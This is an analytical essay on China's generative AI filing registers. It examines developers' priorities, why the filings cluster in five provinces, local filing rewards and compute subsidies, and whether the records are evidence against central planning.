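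Moonshot had moved beyond text even earlier. It released a vision model and an audio model in the spring of 2025, well before Qian's data end, but the register still listed only Kimi. In July 2026, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* introduced K3, a much larger model with 2.8 trillion parameters and built-in vision. Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026) reported that K3 was the largest model available for download and that its performance approached that of Anthropic's Fable. Moonshot also sells tools that make slides, spreadsheets and websites. It best fits Qian's description of a text specialist, but it now has a fairly broad set of products and is still trying to catch up with the most advanced models.

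**Releases in 2026.** In June, Chang (2026) reported in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* that other developers were also pushing further into very large models, with Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) among the leaders. At one point in mid-July, six of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between models, were Chinese (Fortune, 2026). One came from Tencent, which the filings present mainly as an entertainment company. Low prices help explain the Chinese models' popularity, so the ranking suggests that Tencent has a competitive general model but is weaker evidence that the model is among the best.

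China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that by October the leading Chinese models were about 3 per cent behind their American rivals, the smallest gap on record. The state-run newspaper added that a growing group of developers was matching DeepSeek's advances. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, similarly contrasts three leading American frontier developers with a changing group of dozens in China. If that is right, China's AI industry is both varied and crowded.

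Z.ai's spending suggests that quick commercial returns are not its main concern. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the company lost 4.7 billion yuan (about $680 million) in 2025 on revenue of 724 million yuan, and that its research and development costs rose by 45 per cent. MiniMax made an adjusted loss of $250 million on revenue of $79 million. Research was the main cause of Z.ai's loss, although low prices and marketing can also cause losses.

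Z.ai has also been moving away from the deployment work Qian describes. Installing models on customers' own computers fell from 73.7 per cent of its revenue in 2025 to 13.5 per cent in the first half of 2026. The company said these projects are expensive to deliver and maintain, which limits their growth. It shifted to selling standard access to its models online, a business that depends much more directly on how good the models are.

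The evidence for the large platforms is less direct. Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026) gives estimates by the research firm Rhodium Group. Chinese companies were on course to invest 932 billion yuan (about $139 billion) in AI infrastructure in 2026, more than twice as much as the year before. Seven leading developers, including Alibaba and ByteDance, had combined annualised AI revenue of only $10.7 billion. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent 16 billion yuan more than they took in during the first half of the year, compared with a surplus of 170 billion yuan a year earlier. The companies are spending far more than they earn from AI, but data centres run products such as shopping assistants as well as train new models, so the totals don't show how much goes to developing frontier models.

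**Developers' stated goals.** The evidence here is more favourable to Qian. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese laboratories generally take AGI to mean a system "smart enough to do human work", and treat it as one long-term goal among several. A company with that aim could reasonably build both a meeting assistant and a frontier model, and regard both as progress. Caixin Global reports that the platforms and the start-ups agree on the importance of better underlying models, even as they compete over consumer apps or retreat into particular industries. An Alibaba job advertisement for a robotics researcher even counts a passion for AGI in an applicant's favour.

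Qian is therefore right that the leading developers have different products and customers, and that commercial opportunities influence what they build. But the filings don't show that most of them treat frontier models as a secondary priority, and the releases and accounts suggest that several don't. DeepSeek still had only three records in Trivium's count, yet *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that it was raising at least $12 billion from investors by October 2026.

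How each company divides its computing power would be a better test of its priorities. Epoch AI estimates, as 张 reports, that DeepSeek uses more than 70 per cent of its computing power to train models and the rest to serve users. We could learn more about Alibaba's or Tencent's priorities from a similar figure than from their 118 records.

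## Why do five provinces hold most of the filings?

Qian calls geography the most striking pattern in the data. Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang account for over 80 per cent of model development and deployment, and the top three for over 60 per cent. Beijing and Shanghai are cities but rank as provinces. Qian attributes the concentration partly to existing wealth and talent and partly to local subsidies, including cash rewards for companies that complete a filing.

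The filings are clearly concentrated in five provinces. The subsidies are also real, although some have tighter conditions than Qian's summary suggests. It is much less clear that the subsidies caused the concentration.

### How large are the shares?

Trivium China found almost the same pattern in April 2025, when it counted the records in both registers:

| Province | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
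| Beijing | 1,060 | 28.3% |
| Guangdong | 735 | 19.7% |
| Shanghai | 616 | 16.5% |
| Zhejiang | 381 | 10.2% |
| Jiangsu | 186 | 5.0% |
| All others | 748 | 20.0% |
| Missing from the provincial table | 13 | 0.3% |

The missing 13 may belong to companies under the central government. For example, PetroChina's official number for its Kunlun model begins with the Chinese term for "central enterprise", while most numbers on the newer list begin with the name of a province.

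Beijing's and Shanghai's own figures are consistent with this pattern. Beijing had 319 filings by 24 September 2026, according to 北京日报's *北京市新增22款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). The national total was 1,112 at the end of August and 1,245 at the end of October, so Beijing's share was between 26 and 29 per cent. Shanghai had 60 filings around the end of 2024 (Xinmin, 2025), about 20 per cent of the national total. A year later it had 137, about 18 per cent, according to its science and technology commission's report for 2025.

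Beijing has also published a higher figure for its share. In January, Beijing Daily's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) put the city's filings, 201 by its own breakdown, at 30 per cent of the national total. But 201 is only 27 per cent of the 748 filings the CAC had counted by 31 December. The city probably divided its new count by an older national total, since 30 per cent implies a total of about 670, which the country passed in November or December.

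A record shows where the filing organisation is registered, which may not be where its engineers work. Large groups can also appear in several provinces. Alibaba has its headquarters in Hangzhou, Zhejiang, but its food delivery business, Ele.me, has a Shanghai filing number.

### What do cities pay for a filing?

Qian reports that dozens of cities in the five provinces offer one-time rewards of ¥500,000 to ¥5 million (about $71,500 to $715,000) per filing. Xuhui, a district of Shanghai with many AI companies, raised its reward from ¥2 million to ¥5 million between 2023 and 2025.

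Local policy documents confirm that such rewards exist, but the amounts listed are usually maximums. Hangzhou's July 2024 measures offer up to ¥500,000 to a company that completes a filing with the CAC. The amount is based on what the company spent on evaluating the model and related costs, so a company that spent little may get much less.

A draft policy for Beijing's "sub-centre", a district east of the old city, proposed paying companies up to ¥1 million for a generative AI filing and up to ¥200,000 for a deep synthesis filing. A company would have to show that its product worked well in use, and it could receive no more than ¥1 million a year. The smaller reward is more relevant to the study's count because most of the records are deep synthesis entries.

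Qian does not give the conditions for Xuhui's ¥5 million, which matter because a flat payment is a much stronger incentive than covering costs up to that amount. An older Xuhui policy, for companies that set up in the district or move there, also has a maximum of ¥5 million. It offers up to 5 per cent of a company's paid-in capital, so only a company with at least ¥100 million in paid-in capital could receive the full sum.

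### Does Hangzhou's ¥50 million depend on tokens or parameters?

According to Qian, Hangzhou offers ¥50 million for foundation models "trained on 10B+ tokens". Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model learns from. Ten billion would be an oddly low threshold for such a large reward. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, nearly 1,500 times as many. Even Shanghai's sample application form for computing subsidies describes an imaginary company using 25 billion tokens in one stage of training a fairly small model.

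Ten billion parameters would be a more sensible threshold, and the two units are easy to confuse. But Hangzhou's policy texts contain neither. Hangzhou's city government (2025), in *杭州市建设人工智能产业发展高地实施方案*, a draft plan from April of that year, set four conditions for the money:

- The developer owns the model's core technology.
- The model has completed a filing.
- A recognised outside evaluator finds that its performance is internationally leading.
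- Its overall results are good.

A developer that met all four could receive up to ¥50 million towards its training costs. The draft kept the ordinary filing reward at ¥500,000. Hangzhou released the final plan in June 2025, and the summary in *Hangzhou rolls out 20 new policies to build artificial intelligence hub* (2025) gives the same maximum of ¥50 million per project.

A notice from nine Hangzhou agencies in November 2025 comes closer to Qian's description. It offers companies that run online platforms up to ¥50 million for filing a general multimodal model, ¥5 million for a specialised one and ¥500,000 for other models of their own. Filing is the only condition it states, with no threshold in tokens or parameters, though it refers to existing rules for the details.

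In practice, the ¥50 million helps a few very strong developers pay for training. A company that fine-tunes Qwen and files the result can expect at most the smaller reward.

### Vouchers for computing, models and data

A compute voucher (算力券) pays part of the cost of renting computing power. If a company in Shanghai rents chips for ¥1 million, the city may cover up to ¥300,000. The Shanghai government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025) describes similar vouchers for using another company's model and for buying training data. Wenzhou, a smaller city in Zhejiang, adopted model and data vouchers the same year, with much lower limits. A draft policy for Beijing's Zhongguancun technology area proposed especially generous support for companies that use Chinese computing power.

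| Place | What the subsidy covers | Maximum rate | Limit per company | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | Computing power | 30% | None given | ¥600m |
| Shanghai | Other companies' models | 50% | ¥5m | ¥300m |
| Shanghai | Training data | 30% | ¥5m | ¥100m |
| Hangzhou | Computing power | 30% | ¥8m a year | ¥250m a year |
| Zhongguancun (draft) | Chinese computing power | 50% | ¥20m a year | ¥300m a year |
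| Wenzhou | Other companies' models | 30% | ¥0.5m a year | None given |

Several levels of government can add to the same subsidy. A draft from Hangzhou's Shangcheng District would match what a company gets from the city, up to ¥5 million a year. Hangzhou advertises combined support of up to 60 per cent. Shanghai's July 2025 measures let the city and a district together cover all of a young company's computing rent for up to a year.

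Two English summaries give different figures for the size of Hangzhou's programme. *Hangzhou unveils 20 new AI policies to build national innovation hub* (2025) gives ¥10 billion over four years, and the other gives ¥1 billion. The smaller figure must be right, since it matches the ¥250 million a year in the city's own documents.

Companies can generally claim these vouchers without filing a model of their own. The vouchers may well influence where a company operates, but they give it much less reason to file an extra record.

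### What is a reward worth?

Suppose the cooking company from Chengdu sets up in a district that pays a flat ¥500,000 per filing. If it hired an agent for ¥80,000, the highest price sellers quoted to ChinaTalk, it would have ¥420,000 left towards the costs of fine-tuning its chatbot and waiting for approval. With a ¥5 million reward, it would have ¥4.92 million left. Under Hangzhou's rule, which takes the company's costs into account, it might recover little more than the agent's fee.

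Qian argues that rewards of this size are substantial because DeepSeek-R1 cost less than $300,000 to train and MiniMax spent about $535,000 renting computing resources to train M1. Both figures cover only the last stage of training. The $294,000 reported in DeepSeek's R1 paper was mostly for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its scores. But DeepSeek started with V3's base model, and it had already estimated the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million. MiniMax's figure covers three weeks of reinforcement learning on a model it had built earlier.

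The R1 figure is an estimate of computing costs, although Qian warns that it "discounts compute cost". It leaves out the large cost of the base model, as well as salaries and failed experiments.

At about ¥7 to the dollar, the rate Qian uses, the rewards compare with these costs as follows:

| Cost | ¥500,000 reward | ¥5 million reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's fee, ¥80,000 | 6 times the cost | 62 times |
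| Last stage of R1, about ¥2.1m | 24% of the cost | 2.4 times |
| Last stage of M1, about ¥3.7m | 13% | 1.3 times |
| DeepSeek-V3, about ¥39m | 1.3% | 13% |

So a filing reward would make little difference to a company training a frontier model from scratch, but it could easily exceed the whole technical budget of a company that lightly adapts someone else's model. There are many such companies. Of Beijing's 201 filed models in January 2026, 109 were fine-tuned from models already on file.

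### Were the companies there already?

The simplest explanation is that companies file where they have their offices, and AI companies already had offices in these provinces. Trivium gives this reason for DeepSeek, Baidu, Tencent and several others.

A new location would have to compete with places like Hangzhou's Future Sci-Tech City, a development zone on the city's western side where Alibaba has its global headquarters. A Xinhua newspaper report from November 2026 also lists four major provincial laboratories and branches of leading universities there. The zone's management committee counts more than 1,700 financial institutions managing over ¥400 billion. This is promotional material, but a poorer city couldn't assemble anything similar by offering ¥500,000 for a filing.

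The concentration of technology companies, universities and investors in a few cities seems to matter more than the size of a province's economy. Jiangsu has the second-largest economy of any province but only a twentieth of Trivium's records.

The ranking doesn't follow the rewards closely either. Beijing has far more filings than Shanghai, although the maximum reward in the Beijing draft is only a fifth of Xuhui's. Shanghai's share of filings fell slightly during 2025, even though Xuhui had raised its reward by the end of that year. This is only weak evidence that the extra money didn't draw in large numbers of filings, because Xuhui is one of Shanghai's 16 districts and other cities may have raised their own rewards.

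### Do subsidies make companies move?

Some companies move partly because of subsidies. *算力补贴“无感”到账，AI创业“轻装”上阵* (孟, 肖 and 涂, 2026) describes a video start-up with a core team of eight that left Shanghai for Hangzhou's Binjiang district in August 2026. Computing made up almost 90 per cent of its operating costs, and Binjiang covered 60 per cent of computing costs. A co-founder said the company had looked at other cities and found Binjiang's computing support the most considerate, and also valued having customers and suppliers nearby.

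Another founder travelled from Beijing at weekends to supervise the fitting-out of an office in Mosu Space, Xuhui's centre for AI companies. The founder explained to the news site Huanqiu that all the AI industry's resources had gathered there. Local success stories like these are not a random sample, because journalists are unlikely to interview a company that considered moving to Hangzhou and decided against it.

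Both companies moved from one leading province to another. Such moves can change the order of the five, but they can't explain why the five together hold 80 per cent of the filings. Subsidies could explain that share only if they attracted companies from elsewhere or kept companies from leaving.

Filing rewards also seem to be a small part of what local governments spend on AI. Hangzhou's Xihu District had paid out more than ¥300 million in AI subsidies of all kinds by early October 2026, according to the *Hangzhou Daily*. The district had nine filed models. Even if each had earned the city's maximum reward of ¥500,000, the total would be ¥4.5 million, or 1.5 per cent of that sum. A company that chooses Xihu for the money is probably drawn by the district's other subsidies.

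### Do rewards mostly produce paperwork?

A company can also respond to a reward without moving or building anything better, by filing a marginal product it would otherwise have dropped or by filing through a subsidiary in a more generous district. Qian suspects that some entries are "merely geographic arbitrage" of this kind.

Companies have an incentive to file, especially where a district pays a flat sum. Some local governments also make the paperwork easier. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Launches First Algorithm Registration Center, Strengthening AI and Data Regulation* describes a centre that opened in Beijing's Mentougou District in July 2024, whose services include advising companies on their documents for large models. Help like this could increase the number of filings even without a cash reward.

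But a full filing takes months of review, so it is a slow way to collect a ¥5 million reward. Many companies also seem to manage without filing. Shanghai's science and technology commission counts more than 600 large-model companies in Xuhui alone, over four times the number of filings in the whole city. That count includes chip makers and others, so the gap doesn't show that hundreds of developers ignored the reward. But it does make it seem unlikely that every local company rushed to file for the money.

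Paperwork is a more plausible explanation for the deep synthesis records, which are easier to get. Even for those, a ¥200,000 payment was only proposed in one Beijing district, and there is no count of how many companies have received such a payment.

### How could researchers tell the explanations apart?

The three explanations predict different things when a district introduces or raises a reward:

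| Explanation | What should happen after the change |
|---|---|
| Talent and capital were already there | Filings keep growing at about the same rate as in similar districts without a reward |
| Rewards attract companies | More companies arrive, with staff and computing contracts, and other places lose them |
| Rewards attract paperwork | Filings rise, but staff, computing use and the number of active users don't |

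Annual totals for whole provinces are too coarse for this test. In the older registry, the first six digits of each official number are the standard code for a district. IKEA's number, for example, begins with 310104, the code for Xuhui. A researcher could therefore count deep synthesis records by district and month, and compare Xuhui with its neighbours before and after a policy change. Numbers on the newer list show only the province, so the researcher would have to look up each company's address.

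Payment lists would help show which companies responded. Some districts already publish them. For example, 新浪网's *关于下达2025年《西湖区进一步推动人工智能产业发展的若干措施》政策资金的公示* (2026) carries a Xihu notice of payments to nine companies under the district's 2025 AI policy. Researchers could match such lists with the registers and company records to check whether a recipient had moved to the district shortly before filing, and whether its product was still running a year later.

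In their 2026 call for voucher applications, Shanghai's officials ask for even more useful information: a list of the core development staff and whether each person pays tax in Shanghai. These details would quickly distinguish a real office from a postal address, but the applications aren't public.

### Are filings a measure of innovation?

Qian warns against treating filings as achievements, although local officials often do. Beijing advertises that it ranks first in the country in filings, and Future Sci-Tech City lists its 30-odd filed models among its achievements.

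A city's filing count doesn't measure how widely its models are used. In July 2026, Hangzhou had only "dozens" of filed models, according to the Zhejiang outlet Tide News, but it was home to DeepSeek and Qwen, which the outlet ranked first and second in the world among open models by use. A filing from a company that adapts Qwen adds as much to the total as the filing for Qwen itself.

Provincial governments can also easily find another measure on which they do well. Shandong, an industrial province on the east coast, had 75 records in Trivium's table. According to China News Service, an official there said in July 2026 that 317 of the province's large-model products had passed third-party tests. The official also said that Shandong had more of the country's top 50 industrial models than any other province. These figures may reflect real strength in factory software, much of which would never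 need a public filing.

Beijing's breakdown of its 201 models is more informative than the total. Developers there built 92 of the models independently, and 80 of the 201 were for particular industries. If other cities published the same details, readers could distinguish original models from adaptations, but they still couldn't judge the models' quality.

### Is the competition worth the money?

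The best argument for local competition is that it lowers costs for companies that could not otherwise afford to experiment. The video start-up in Binjiang can test an idea for less than half the usual computing bill. Districts also have a reason to improve their services when companies can go elsewhere. Binjiang pays its subsidy into a company's cloud account without requiring an application. Its officials were looking for more computing support and models after companies asked for a wider choice.

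However, a company's move from Shanghai to Hangzhou may cost taxpayers money without creating any new activity nationally. If Shanghai then raises its own subsidy to keep the next company, both cities pay more for much the same result. Qian also worries about waste because many local governments are short of money. Poorer provinces can't easily match the offers, so the competition may widen the gap between regions.

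Vouchers have some protection against waste. A company must usually pay part of the bill, and Shanghai requires an audit and computer logs of when each training job started and ended, to the second. That protection is weaker when the subsidy covers the whole rent, because the company has little reason to economise.

Filing rewards are harder to justify, because a company with a public-facing chatbot must file anyway and the reward often pays it for obeying the law. But the total cost is probably modest. If all 446 filings in 2025 had earned ¥500,000 each, the national total would have been ¥223 million, less than Hangzhou's annual budget for compute vouchers. At ¥5 million each, it would have been about ¥2.2 billion, but few places seem to pay that much. The bigger problem may be that the rewards distort the filing statistics.

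Shanghai's newest plan puts more emphasis on helping companies use AI. In October 2026 the city promised industrial service companies up to ¥5 million each for using models and buying data, and up to 30 per cent of the cost of renting computing power, according to Phoenix's finance desk. A company that calls an existing model from its internal software could benefit without appearing in the registers.

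## Do the filings show that there is no central plan?

The study's headline calls Chinese AI "a free-for-all, not a central plan", but the text describes a hybrid. Qian writes in the closing paragraph that regional competition shapes the industry as much as "centrally-driven technological ambition" does, which still leaves the central government a large role. How far the filings support the headline depends on what one means by a central plan.

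The state could build the leading models itself, in its own companies and laboratories. It could leave the building to private firms but tell each of them what to work on. Or it could announce goals, put money and rules behind them, and let firms and cities compete to reach them. These would leave different traces in the registers:

| What the central government does | What one would expect in the records | What the records show |
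|---|---|---|
| Builds the models | State bodies own most of the leading models | Private companies own most of them |
| Assigns tasks to firms | Each firm keeps to its own field | Firms have specialities but file many of the same products |
| Sets goals and lets others compete | Many private filers, a lot of duplication, and clusters where local officials offer support | All of these |

The filings are good evidence that the state doesn't build most of the models the public can use. They are weaker evidence that officials don't assign tasks to developers. Qian stresses that the leading developers specialise, but we would expect that too if officials had divided up the work. The overlap between developers is better evidence against assigned tasks. All four big platforms, for example, have filed tools for making virtual humans, and an official assigning tasks would be unlikely to give four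 companies the same one. The companies' specialities also follow their older businesses, such as Alibaba's shopping sites, so they are easy to explain without instructions from the state.

The filings are not evidence against central goal-setting, because a government that set goals and let companies compete would produce roughly the records Qian found. A country with no plan at all might produce them too. To tell which of these describes China, we have to look at what the central government does outside the registers.

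### National goals since 2017

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national plan for AI, available in English as DigiChina's *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017). The plan combined state direction with market competition. It aimed for the core AI industry to be worth more than ¥150 billion by 2020, ¥400 billion by 2025 and ¥1 trillion by 2030, and for China to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. One of its basic principles was to use the socialist system's ability to "concentrate forces to do major undertakings". Another, "Market-Dominant", left the choice of technical approach largely to companies.

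Triolo and Goodrich (2018) pointed out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that the Chinese technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. The plan therefore didn't create the industry, though it may have sped it up.

The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is more about using AI than inventing it. According to the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *Opinions of the State Council* (2025), the policy aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The State Council addressed it to provincial governments and ministries rather than to companies. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, coordinates the work, and each region adapts it to local conditions. The State Council also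 promises to support the exploration of several technical paths for the models themselves, so the variety that Qian found among developers is compatible with official policy.

*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), published a month before the August policy, described AI Plus as a "policy meme", a rallying cry that helps officials and companies find resources for a shared ambition without giving any ministry specific instructions. The August policy added targets and a coordinator but left most of the details to others.

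In March 2026, after the period covered by Qian's data, China's legislature approved a five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. The economist Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI in it, compared with six in the previous plan. Chorzempa contributed to *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a forum of specialists run by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy.

Readers differed on how urgent the plan sounded. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlighted its promise of "extraordinary measures" to support China's bid for leadership in AI and other technologies. A commentary published the same month, Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), found the tone on AI "remarkably subdued". Johanna Costigan's contribution to the DigiChina forum helps explain the difference. The plan has much on spreading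 AI through the economy but little on AGI, which it treats as something for researchers to explore. The government's annual work report for 2026 doesn't mention AGI at all.

The plan also aims for companies to lead innovation. One chapter of EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation, calls for strengthening the "dominant position of enterprises" in innovation. Under it, leading companies would get more say over technical approaches, partners and spending when they take on national research projects. Ben Murphy, another contributor to the forum, links this to an old worry among officials that discoveries in state universities don't reach the companies that could sell them. "Enterprises" includes state-owned ones, so the chapter doesn't apply only to private firms. Still, if companies lead AI development, that is partly what the planners want.

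The plan does bind officials. *China's AI Policies*, a draft comparison with the United States by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, explains that a new planning law requires local governments to make their own arrangements in line with the plan. Central funds must also go first to the plan's major projects. For companies, though, the plan is closer to a statement of priorities. Paul Triolo, who had written about the 2017 plan, told the forum that five-year plans had "given up their planning aura in favor of high-level guidance".

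### Where the state does assign tasks

State-owned companies get more direct instructions. In August 2025 the commission that supervises centrally owned companies published a list of 40 "strategic and high-value" uses of AI for them, according to Economic Daily's *From “Bonsai-Style” Pilots to “Rainforest-Scale” Applications* (2025). *Central SOEs key engines of 'AI Plus' industrial push* (Zhong, 2026) reports that in January 2026 an official at the commission announced it would write an AI strategy for these companies.

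The following month the commission's chairman told them to raise their "political stance" and organise the layout of whole industries, according to China Daily. A day later Premier Li Qiang called for a comprehensive push in AI innovation, industrial growth and application, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026).

Qian's data leave out internal systems, so little of this activity would appear in them. That may explain why Qian finds that private companies dominated deployment in 2025, while Singer and Sheehan report that state-owned companies and local governments took the lead in new projects with DeepSeek's models, despite heavy debts. Singer and Sheehan also report that venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter. Both accounts can be right if private firms mostly launched public apps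 while state bodies mostly used AI internally.

### Money, chips and data

With private companies, the central government relies more on incentives. Charles Sun, a fellow at Yale, gave examples to the DigiChina forum. The finance ministry has proposed treating domestic products as 20 per cent cheaper when officials compare bids for government contracts. Subsidies have reportedly halved the electricity costs of some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. Z.ai adapted its models to chips from Huawei and Cambricon before the five-year plan was final, because it effectively had to do so to win large public contracts. In Sun's view, the state is making its preferred choice the cheapest one, without telling companies which models to build or which chips to use.

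The pressure over chips may sometimes be more direct than that. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reports in its *China Bulletin* (2026) that Chinese leaders have pressed AI laboratories to use domestic hardware. They haven't pressed the laboratories similarly over how they train their models. Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai have all been accused of distilling other companies' models on a large scale, and the commission expected DeepSeek to keep using the method.

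State investment funds are older than the national AI plan. Between 2013 and 2018, Chinese governments set up an average of 238 venture capital funds a year, and Singer and Sheehan argue that the 2017 plan mainly redirected this existing system towards AI. Private venture capital is concentrated on the coast, but government funds are more spread out, so they can pay for inland projects that private investors would ignore.

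The central government has also tried to organise the supply of data. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a research paper for the same American commission, traces the policy. In 2020 the Communist Party's leadership declared data a factor of production, alongside land, labour, capital and technology. In 2023 the government set up a national data agency and issued accounting rules that let companies list some data as an asset on their balance sheets.

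Central planning is easiest to see in computing infrastructure. The five-year plan continues work on a national network that pools computing power and sends jobs to underused data centres. Kendra Schaefer, a partner at Trivium China, told the DigiChina forum that the plan is also meant to stop local officials from wasting money on data centres that lack power or customers. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half, yet data centres there were using only 20 to 30 per cent of capacity, according to Luong.

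A record in the registers names a service and its provider, but not the chips that run it, who pays for the electricity or where the training data came from. Qian's study therefore covers the part of the industry where companies have the most freedom, and leaves out the inputs that the central government influences most.

Every filing is subject to one central power, the CAC's ability to keep a public chatbot offline until its answers are acceptable. This limits what models may say more than it determines which models companies build. But the evidence for a "free-for-all" still comes from a system of central control, which the government intends to strengthen. It has promised improvements to filing in its AI Plus policy and stronger algorithm registration in its five-year plan.

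### Has the study caught the state in a relaxed period?

Singer and Sheehan argue that Chinese AI policy moves in cycles. When leaders think the country is behind in technology, they loosen the rules to encourage growth. When they feel strong, they tighten control. The paper divides the years since 2017 into four periods:

| Period | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Heavy investment and few rules |
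| 2020 to late 2022 | Strong, with a healthy economy | A crackdown on technology companies and the first algorithm rules |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind after ChatGPT, with a weak economy | Softer rules and more help for companies |
| Since early 2025 | Strong again after DeepSeek, but with a weak economy | Still unsettled |

During the crackdown, regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, the payments company, and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. Yet most of Qian's data come from after ChatGPT's release, when the government was deliberately giving companies more freedom. The filings may show how the state behaves when it wants companies to catch up, and it may behave differently once they have.

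Signs of tighter control had already appeared in 2025. Officials in Zhejiang were reportedly screening investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders, and had told headhunters to stop approaching its staff. Some employees had reportedly handed in their passports because they might know state secrets. Yet DeepSeek's entries in the registers would look the same with or without these restrictions.

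In November 2026 the government promised AI legislation covering data, computing power, algorithms and important applications, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), an automated news summary. Officials were also preparing safety standards for developing and using AI. The reports gave no timetable, so it is too early to say how much freedom companies would lose.

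Four periods are a small sample from which to derive a rule, and Singer and Sheehan say the latest one doesn't fit the earlier pattern. For the first time since 2017, confidence in the technology and the state of the economy are pulling policy in opposite directions.

Companies and scholars also resist government control. In January 2026 Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, collected examples in ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*. Alibaba and Tencent once refused to hand over customers' loan data to a national credit-scoring scheme. The first draft of the generative AI rules, in April 2023, required developers to ensure that their training data were true and accurate. After scholars objected and companies, especially Baidu, lobbied quietly, the final version required only that developers take effective measures to improve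 the data.

Ding expected another such fight over the December 2025 draft rules on AI companions. The draft would have required companies to get separate consent from users before training on their conversations, whereas existing standards let companies do so unless the user opts out. Private firms, then, have some influence over the details of the rules they work under. That supports Qian's picture of a hybrid, though the government still decides.

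### How cities compete to carry out national goals

Qian treats competition between local governments as an alternative to central planning. Other researchers describe it as one way central plans are carried out. After the 2017 plan, provinces and cities wrote their own AI strategies, built research parks and offered subsidies, each hoping to become a national hub. Singer and Sheehan see the same pattern in AI Plus. Liaoning, an industrial province in the north-east, responded with a target of ¥100 billion for its AI industry by 2027, centred on the cities of Shenyang and Dalian. The central government didn't need to choose the cities or the figure, because provincial officials want to attract investment and show their superiors that they are competent.

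Local officials don't always wait for a national document. According to ChinAI, Hangzhou opened an "AI Town" on 9 July 2017, eleven days before the State Council released its plan. The town brought together Alibaba, Zhejiang University, local businesses and graduates returning from abroad, and in 2019 it paid out ¥43 million for research, office costs and cloud services. Hangzhou's officials may have known what was coming, since the plan is dated 8 July. Either way, it is hard to say whether the town was a local idea or a central one.

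The map of filings fits national policy better than Qian's account suggests. The new five-year plan supports three international innovation centres: one around Beijing, one in Shanghai and the Yangtze River Delta, and one in the area around Guangdong, Hong Kong and Macao. The five provinces that dominate the filings are all in these regions, since Zhejiang and Jiangsu belong to the Yangtze River Delta. This doesn't show that the government put the companies there, because it probably chose regions that were already strong. But since the national plan supports the same places, the concentration can't be evidence against a national design.

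National policy also gives inland provinces a role that wouldn't appear in the filings. *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”* (Kong and Li, 2026) describes the "East Data, West Computing" programme, which sends computing work from the coast to regions with cheaper land and energy. A chatbot from a Shanghai company counts towards Shanghai's total even if it runs on servers in Guizhou.

Rivalry can also hinder central goals, as the half-empty data centres show. The central government's attempt to restrain local building in the new plan suggests that it accepts competition as long as the waste doesn't become too expensive. It hasn't similarly restrained rewards for filings, perhaps because they cost much less.

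### What is hard to square with one coordinated race

Qian disputes the idea that China "as a whole is tightly united under central government guidance" in a race against the United States. This idea is narrower than central planning in general, and the study's case against it is quite strong.

A government directing a single national AI effort with too few advanced chips would want to concentrate them in a few laboratories. Chinese companies have instead trained many large models separately. Jernite and colleagues counted the organisations that had published an original model with at least 250 billion parameters on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, since the start of 2025, and found fifteen Chinese organisations and four American ones. The count understates American activity because the leading American companies mostly keep their models private, but fifteen separate efforts are still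 a lot for a country that is short of chips. Chinese cities also spend public money attracting start-ups from one another.

Even the central government is less united than the phrase "central plan" suggests. The science ministry led AI policy after 2017, the CAC became dominant during the crackdown, and the planning agency gained influence after ChatGPT. Singer and Sheehan describe this as fierce competition within the bureaucracy.

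The government may want this rivalry. Jernite and colleagues argue that Chinese policy assumes many viable developers and uses competition law to stop any one company from controlling the market. Publishing models openly also makes duplication less wasteful, because developers can learn from one another's work.

The reply is reasonable, but if private ownership, duplicated work and quarrels between cities all count as the plan in action, no set of records could count against a plan. The term "central plan" would also fit countries that nobody considers centrally planned. In the DigiChina forum, Chorzempa found "striking similarities" between the Chinese plan and the American government's AI Action Plan. Both governments treat AI as crucial to strategic competition and aim to speed up its development and use. The main difference is that the Chinese state intervenes more, particularly to replace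 foreign chips. "Industrial policy" would describe the Chinese approach better than "central plan", and nothing in the filings conflicts with that description.

### Are open models a state strategy?

Most leading Chinese developers let anyone download their models, and Luong presents this as a state-backed strategy. The national government has encouraged open AI platforms since 2017, and local governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have each invested millions in open-source AI. By Epoch AI's count, the number of open Chinese models rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025.

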